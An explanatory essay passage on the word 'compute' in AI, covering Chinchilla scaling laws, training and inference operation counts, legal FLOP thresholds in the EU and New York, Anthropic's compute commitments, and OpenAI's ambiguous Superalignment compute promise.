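Because C depends on the product of N and D, a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. With ten times as much compute, they would make the model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much data. They favored size even though, in their results, doubling the data lowered the loss slightly more than doubling the parameters did. The reason, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, is that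 a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. "Compute-optimal" in the title describes a model whose size and training data give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind. In one set of experiments, they trained models of various sizes with each of nine fixed amounts of compute, between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 operations. For each amount, the loss fell as the models grew, reached a minimum and rose again, because the compute ran out before the largest models had trained on enough data. The minima showed that size and data should grow at almost the same rate, so with ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large. Two other methods gave similar results.

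Hoffmann and colleagues traced the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how much training changes the parameters at each step. Developers usually lower it during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for all their models, so they estimated the results of shorter training from models partway through a long run. A model whose schedule ended at that point would have done better. Most of Kaplan and colleagues' models were also much smaller than those Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

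To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. They also fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The first term is the error that would remain even for an ideal model, the second falls as the model grows, and the third falls with more data. The table uses this formula for the predicted losses. MMLU is a test of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

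| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| MMLU score | 60.0% | 67.6% |

The budgets for Gopher and Chinchilla are only roughly equal. For Gopher, Hoffmann and colleagues used a figure of 5.76 × 10^23 operations, though their fuller count gives 6.3 × 10^23. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) uses slightly different token counts and gives 5.46 × 10^23 for Gopher and 5.63 × 10^23 for Chinchilla. These differences hardly affect the comparison, since by Kaplan and colleagues' formula 17 per cent more compute lowers the loss by less than 1 per cent. More importantly, Chinchilla also used an improved training algorithm, so the better split may not account for the whole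 gain. The two models' predicted losses differ by less than 3 per cent, so a small change in loss can accompany a large change in test scores.

Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. Substituting it into the budget formula gives C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N^2. Under this rule, the best model for GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 operations would have had about 51 billion parameters and trained on about a trillion tokens.

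The vocabulary was still unsettled in 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote "compute budget", "computational budget" and "FLOPs budget" for the same quantity.

### Inference compute

A compute-optimal model is optimal only for training. Every token that a model later reads or writes takes another forward pass, or about 2N operations. Inference compute therefore overtakes training compute once users have put more than three times as many tokens through the model as it trained on:

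2 × N × tokens processed = 6 × N × D, so tokens processed = 3 × D.

Chinchilla reaches this point at 4.2 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues mentioned the advantage of a smaller model, and Sevilla and colleagues used the phrase "inference compute" in 2022, but the early scaling formulas optimised training alone. A developer who expects heavy use can save compute overall by training a small model on far more than the recommended 20 tokens per parameter.

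Developers now do this on a large scale. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 21,000 for each of its 1.7 billion parameters. Training took 3.7 × 10^23 operations, more than for GPT-3, which is about a hundred times larger. Developers also have models write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which raises the inference compute for each question.

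Researchers still use 6ND in 2026, with some changes. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so *UberWeb* counts only those. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token, so training it on 17 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Counting all the parameters would make the figure about 30 times higher.

Reinforcement learning, which follows the initial training on text, needs a separate calculation because the model writes several answers to each prompt before the training program adjusts it towards the better ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2N operations to write each token and 6N to train on it, or 8N in total. Comparing the answers with those of a fixed reference model adds another 2N. Part of what developers call training compute therefore goes to running the model.

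Ilya Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling" and predicted a new age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). But training compute has kept growing.

### How far the noun has spread

Researchers in other sciences also use the noun and the formula. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) has an appendix called "Compute Metric", which uses 6ND to report the compute for its chemistry models in petaflop-days.

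There seems to be no published count of how often researchers use "compute" as a noun. The nearest substitute is in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), which tracks "compute-related terms" in the abstracts of machine-learning papers from 2012 to 2021. In topics where these terms are more common, purely academic teams write a smaller share of the papers. For natural language processing, a 10 per cent increase in the terms goes with a 2.43 per cent fall in the presence of such teams. This is evidence about who can afford the research, but weak evidence about the noun, because related terms can become more common without any change in grammar. Even a search for "compute" alone would find many verbs, as in "we compute the average".

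In its entry for *compute*, updated in October 2025, Merriam-Webster writes that the noun has been used increasingly in computing over the last decade, especially in connection with cloud services and AI. It describes the noun as "more jargon than slang".

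## What "compute" means now: hardware, operations, spending and access

Dictionaries define the modern noun broadly. Merriam-Webster includes any computational power or resources that a computer or program needs to work. Dictionary.com lists "processing, memory, and storage resources", which includes the storage that Amazon sold as a separate product in 2006. Neither definition mentions a number of operations or a sum of money, though people in AI use the word for both.

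Merriam-Webster's quotations use "compute" in more ways than its definition covers. One writer explains it as millions of Nvidia GPUs, enough data centres and cheap electricity. In another quotation, from October 2025, an unnamed source complains about access, saying that OpenAI "is struggling to get enough compute for ChatGPT".

In AI, "compute" has four main senses. A more specific phrase can often replace it, and the phrase that fits best usually shows which sense the speaker meant.

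| Sense | Definition | Usual units | Test phrase | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A stock of chips and the power to run them | GPUs, gigawatts | "They are building more compute" | "data centres full of chips" |
| Operations | The total arithmetic in a job | FLOP | "The new model took more compute to train" | "arithmetic operations" |
| Spending | Money paid or promised for computing | Dollars | "Compute is our largest expense" | "the computing bill" |
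| Access | Permission to use machines for a time | GPU-hours, or a share of a cluster | "My team cannot get enough compute" | "time on the machines" |

### Chips and gigawatts

In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, committed more than $100 billion over ten years to secure "up to 5 gigawatts of compute" from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). A gigawatt is a unit of electric power, so the figure describes how much electricity the machines can draw, not how fast they calculate. It is still a practical unit for a company that uses many kinds of chip, because a simple count would add together chips of very different speeds. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's and Google's own chips as well as GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

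Some deals are described by both chip count and power capacity. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) describes a contract for capacity at Colossus, a SpaceX computing site, with more than 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 megawatts. That is about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, including any power used for cooling, networking and other equipment. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites reports that a deal with Google covers up to a million of Google's chips and more than a gigawatt, or roughly 1 kilowatt per chip. Amazon's 5 gigawatts could power about 3.7 million chips at the first rate and 5 million at the second. Newer chips tend to perform more operations for the same energy, so a gigawatt of hardware installed in 2026 can do more work than a gigawatt installed in 2023.

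### Operations in the law

Legislators mostly regulate compute as a number of operations, though they seldom use the noun. Under the EU's AI Act (2024), regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has extra duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 50 times the threshold amount.

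The European Commission did use the noun in its July 2025 guidelines on these rules, in the phrase "training compute". Developers may estimate it from chip time or by counting operations, the two methods in OpenAI's 2018 post, and the Commission gives the 6ND formula for the count. It expects estimates to be accurate to within 30 per cent. OpenAI had accepted much larger errors, but it was estimating other laboratories' training runs from published papers, whereas developers have their own records.

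The New York State Senate's 2025 text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and had a "compute cost" above $100 million. The bill defined this cost as the developer's reasonable assessment of what the compute used in training would cost at average published US prices for "cloud compute" when training began. A company that owned its chips would therefore have used the market price of renting similar machines, not its actual costs. The commentary *RTFB* (2025) calls the definition "as clear and generous as one could hope", although the bill never defined "compute" itself.

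New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers who spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill with these cost thresholds on 19 December 2025, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), but she and legislative leaders had already agreed to replace them. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so the term "compute cost" stayed in the statute for about three months.

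The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as one whose training took "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". California's law has the same wording. Large developers are now identified by a revenue test of $500 million a year. "Computing power" is more familiar than "compute" but less exact here, because power normally means a rate and 10^26 operations is an amount of work. The EU's phrase "amount of computation" avoids this problem.

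The laws also differ in which operations they count. The AI Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, mention pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. New York's amended text lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but does not mention synthetic data. A developer that uses one model to write a large amount of training text for another might therefore calculate different totals under the two laws.

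A count of operations doesn't measure the quality of the training method. Chinchilla outscored Gopher with about the same training compute. If better methods halved the operations needed for a given level of ability, a developer could match a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP using only 6 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold. Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, can also keep a capable model below a threshold, so New York's 2025 bill also covered models distilled from frontier models. A FLOP threshold is useful because a developer can estimate the total before training begins, when there is no finished model to test.

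### Anthropic's $900 billion

As Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, its filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission reported compute as an expense. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes an amendment of 2 November, in which the company attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to "$5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments" and $2.0 billion of charges for a donation-matching programme. The company added that this compute cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, so the same spending can buy different amounts of compute.

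In "$5.0 billion of compute", the noun refers to what the money buys, as it did in Sam Altman's "$60MM of compute" in 2016. When Forlini calls compute Anthropic's "number one operating expense", the noun refers to the cost itself.

In the same amendment, Anthropic reported purchase commitments and leases of about $895.4 billion, "substantially all of which is related to compute and infrastructure". Anthropic listed infrastructure beside compute, though someone using the hardware sense might count the data centres as compute too. By 10 November the total had risen to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

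Some of this money may never be spent. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says that about $213.8 billion of the earlier total came with termination rights or with conditions, such as partners obtaining finance. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments outside the total. Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. At that rate, spending $900.9 billion would take almost 23 years.

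Commitments also don't reliably show how many operations Anthropic will perform, because prices will change before 2045 and some contracts may require the company to pay for capacity it doesn't use. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote "AI and Compute" and now runs Anthropic, said in December 2025 that he has to arrange capacity years before he knows how much revenue it will bring. If he arranges too little, Anthropic may lose customers to competitors, and if he arranges too much, it may be unable to pay.

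### Access and OpenAI's 20 per cent

A developer can have the money for compute and still lack access to it. In its October filing, as Forlini reports, Anthropic wrote that its work depends on "access to enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". It warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply it with computing capacity but also compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs". PitchBook raised its score for Anthropic's "compute independence" from 5.0 to 8.0 after details of the Colossus contract became public. The increase seems generous, because the contract can end on 90 days' notice, as Cape Fear Advisors point out.

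Access can also mean how a company divides its machines among its own teams. In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

The promise had no unit, and "over the next four years" could mean either that the team would have certain machines for four years or that it would use up a fixed amount of machine time over that period. Journalists and other writers paraphrased the promise differently. The Decoder wrote of 20 per cent of "today's secured computing power", which keeps the amount fixed. The South China Morning Post left out "to date", so its version could include compute that OpenAI had yet to acquire. The Center for AI Safety described the team as having "20% of OpenAI's compute",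 which sounds like a continuing share. Leike himself shortened the promise when he tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

The differences are large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had 10,000 GPUs under one-year contracts in July 2023, kept renewing those contracts, and doubled its total number of GPUs every year.

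| Reading of the promise | GPUs for the team | GPU-years over four years |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the machine time already under contract, spread over four years | 500 on average | 2,000 |
| A fifth of the GPUs that OpenAI had in July 2023, for four years | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| A fifth of all the GPUs that OpenAI has in each year | 2,000, rising to 16,000 | 30,000 |

The words "to date" are strong evidence against the last reading, but the other two still differ by a factor of four. The gap would shrink with longer contracts and disappear with four-year contracts.

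Fortune (2024) reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had never allocated the team this compute, citing half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work. Leike, who resigned that month, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team the same month, with more than three quarters of the four years left in which it could have supplied most of a fixed amount. If Fortune's sources were right, the team therefore never received the promised amount on any of these readings.

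### One training run in all four senses

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 GPUs for 90 days. Each GPU has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, about that of Nvidia's H100 with 16-bit numbers, and utilisation is 40 per cent. The number of operations is

10^5 GPUs × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP,

or 3.6 million petaflop/s-days. The machine time is

10^5 GPUs × 90 days × 24 hours = 216 million GPU-hours.

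At the Colossus rate of 1.36 kilowatts per GPU, the hardware needs about 136 megawatts. If it draws that much throughout, it uses about 295 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost $24 million at an assumed 8 cents each.

The rental cost is harder to estimate. Each dollar in the hourly price of a GPU adds $216 million to the total. PitchBook puts the Colossus contract at $1.25 billion a month, and dividing this by 220,000 GPUs and 730 hours gives $7.78 per GPU-hour, or nearly $1.7 billion for the run. This is probably too high, since Cape Fear Advisors describe the same monthly payment as covering two clusters. If the second cluster were as large as the first, the estimate would fall by half. The Amazon deal doesn't give a usable hourly price, because 5 gigawatts is a maximum and the payments run over ten years.

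| Sense | Amount | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 100,000 GPUs, 136 megawatts | 1.36 kilowatts per GPU |
| Operations | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 40 per cent utilisation, 16-bit peak speed |
| Spending | $216 million per dollar of hourly price, perhaps up to $1.7 billion | Price of a GPU-hour |
| Access | 216 million GPU-hours | Use of every GPU for all 90 days |

Changing an assumption affects some of these amounts but not others. The run performs 2.3 × 10^26 operations at 30 per cent utilisation and 3.9 × 10^26 at 50 per cent, but the rent is the same. An H100 can work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a developer who switched to them would perform about twice as many operations in the same GPU-hours at the same utilisation. A higher rental price raises only the spending. If a developer needs a fixed 3.1 × 10^26 operations, however, utilisation also affects spending, because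 at 30 per cent the developer would have to pay for 288 million GPU-hours instead of 216 million.

These uncertainties hardly affect whether the run in this example crosses the legal thresholds. It passes the EU's 10^25 FLOP after about three days and New York's 10^26 after 29. The whole run would stay under New York's threshold only if utilisation were below 13 per cent.

New York's original cost test would have been more sensitive to prices. On the same assumptions, 10^26 operations take 69 million GPU-hours, which cost more than $100 million at any price above $1.44 an hour. But if performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, as Epoch AI found for recent chips, a run that costs $200 million today will cost less than $100 million in under two years. Some models trained with more than 10^26 operations would then have fallen outside the original law only because computing had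 become cheaper.

### Dan Perry's complaint

The journalist Dan Perry asks in *“Compute” Is a Jargonistic Scourge. Ban It!* (2026) whether an executive who boasts of "more compute" has more chips, energy, data centres, capital expenditure, cloud access, GPU-hours, engineering talent or time. He argues that good technical terms narrow a meaning, while "compute" merges all of these into an abstraction. He prefers "computing power", "processing capacity", "servers" or "machines".

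He also objects that the word turns a verb into a noun, as if a joke were an "amuse". This is his weakest point, since the noun is older than the verb and its modern sense probably came from shortening longer phrases. One of his readers replied that English speakers already use "ask" and "pour" as nouns without much offence, and that people should choose jargon to suit the setting.

Perry is more persuasive when he compares "compute" to the euphemisms George Orwell criticised. The word makes it easy to discuss huge buildings full of machines that use a lot of electricity as if they were a quantity like rainfall. He also thinks people use it partly to show that they belong to the technology world. That is plausible, although the word's spread through contracts and budgets suggests it is useful as well.

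A general term like "compute" is useful when the details are still open or when several kinds of machine will do. Anthropic has signed contracts for capacity well into the 2030s and cannot know exactly which chips it will be using by then. "Energy" is similarly broad, covering oil, gas and electricity, and people add a unit when they need to be exact.

Perry's preferred phrases would not remove the ambiguity either. The Decoder used "computing power" when it reported OpenAI's promise, and readers still could not tell how many machines the team would get or for how long. OpenAI could have kept "compute" and answered both questions by giving a number of GPU-hours for each year.
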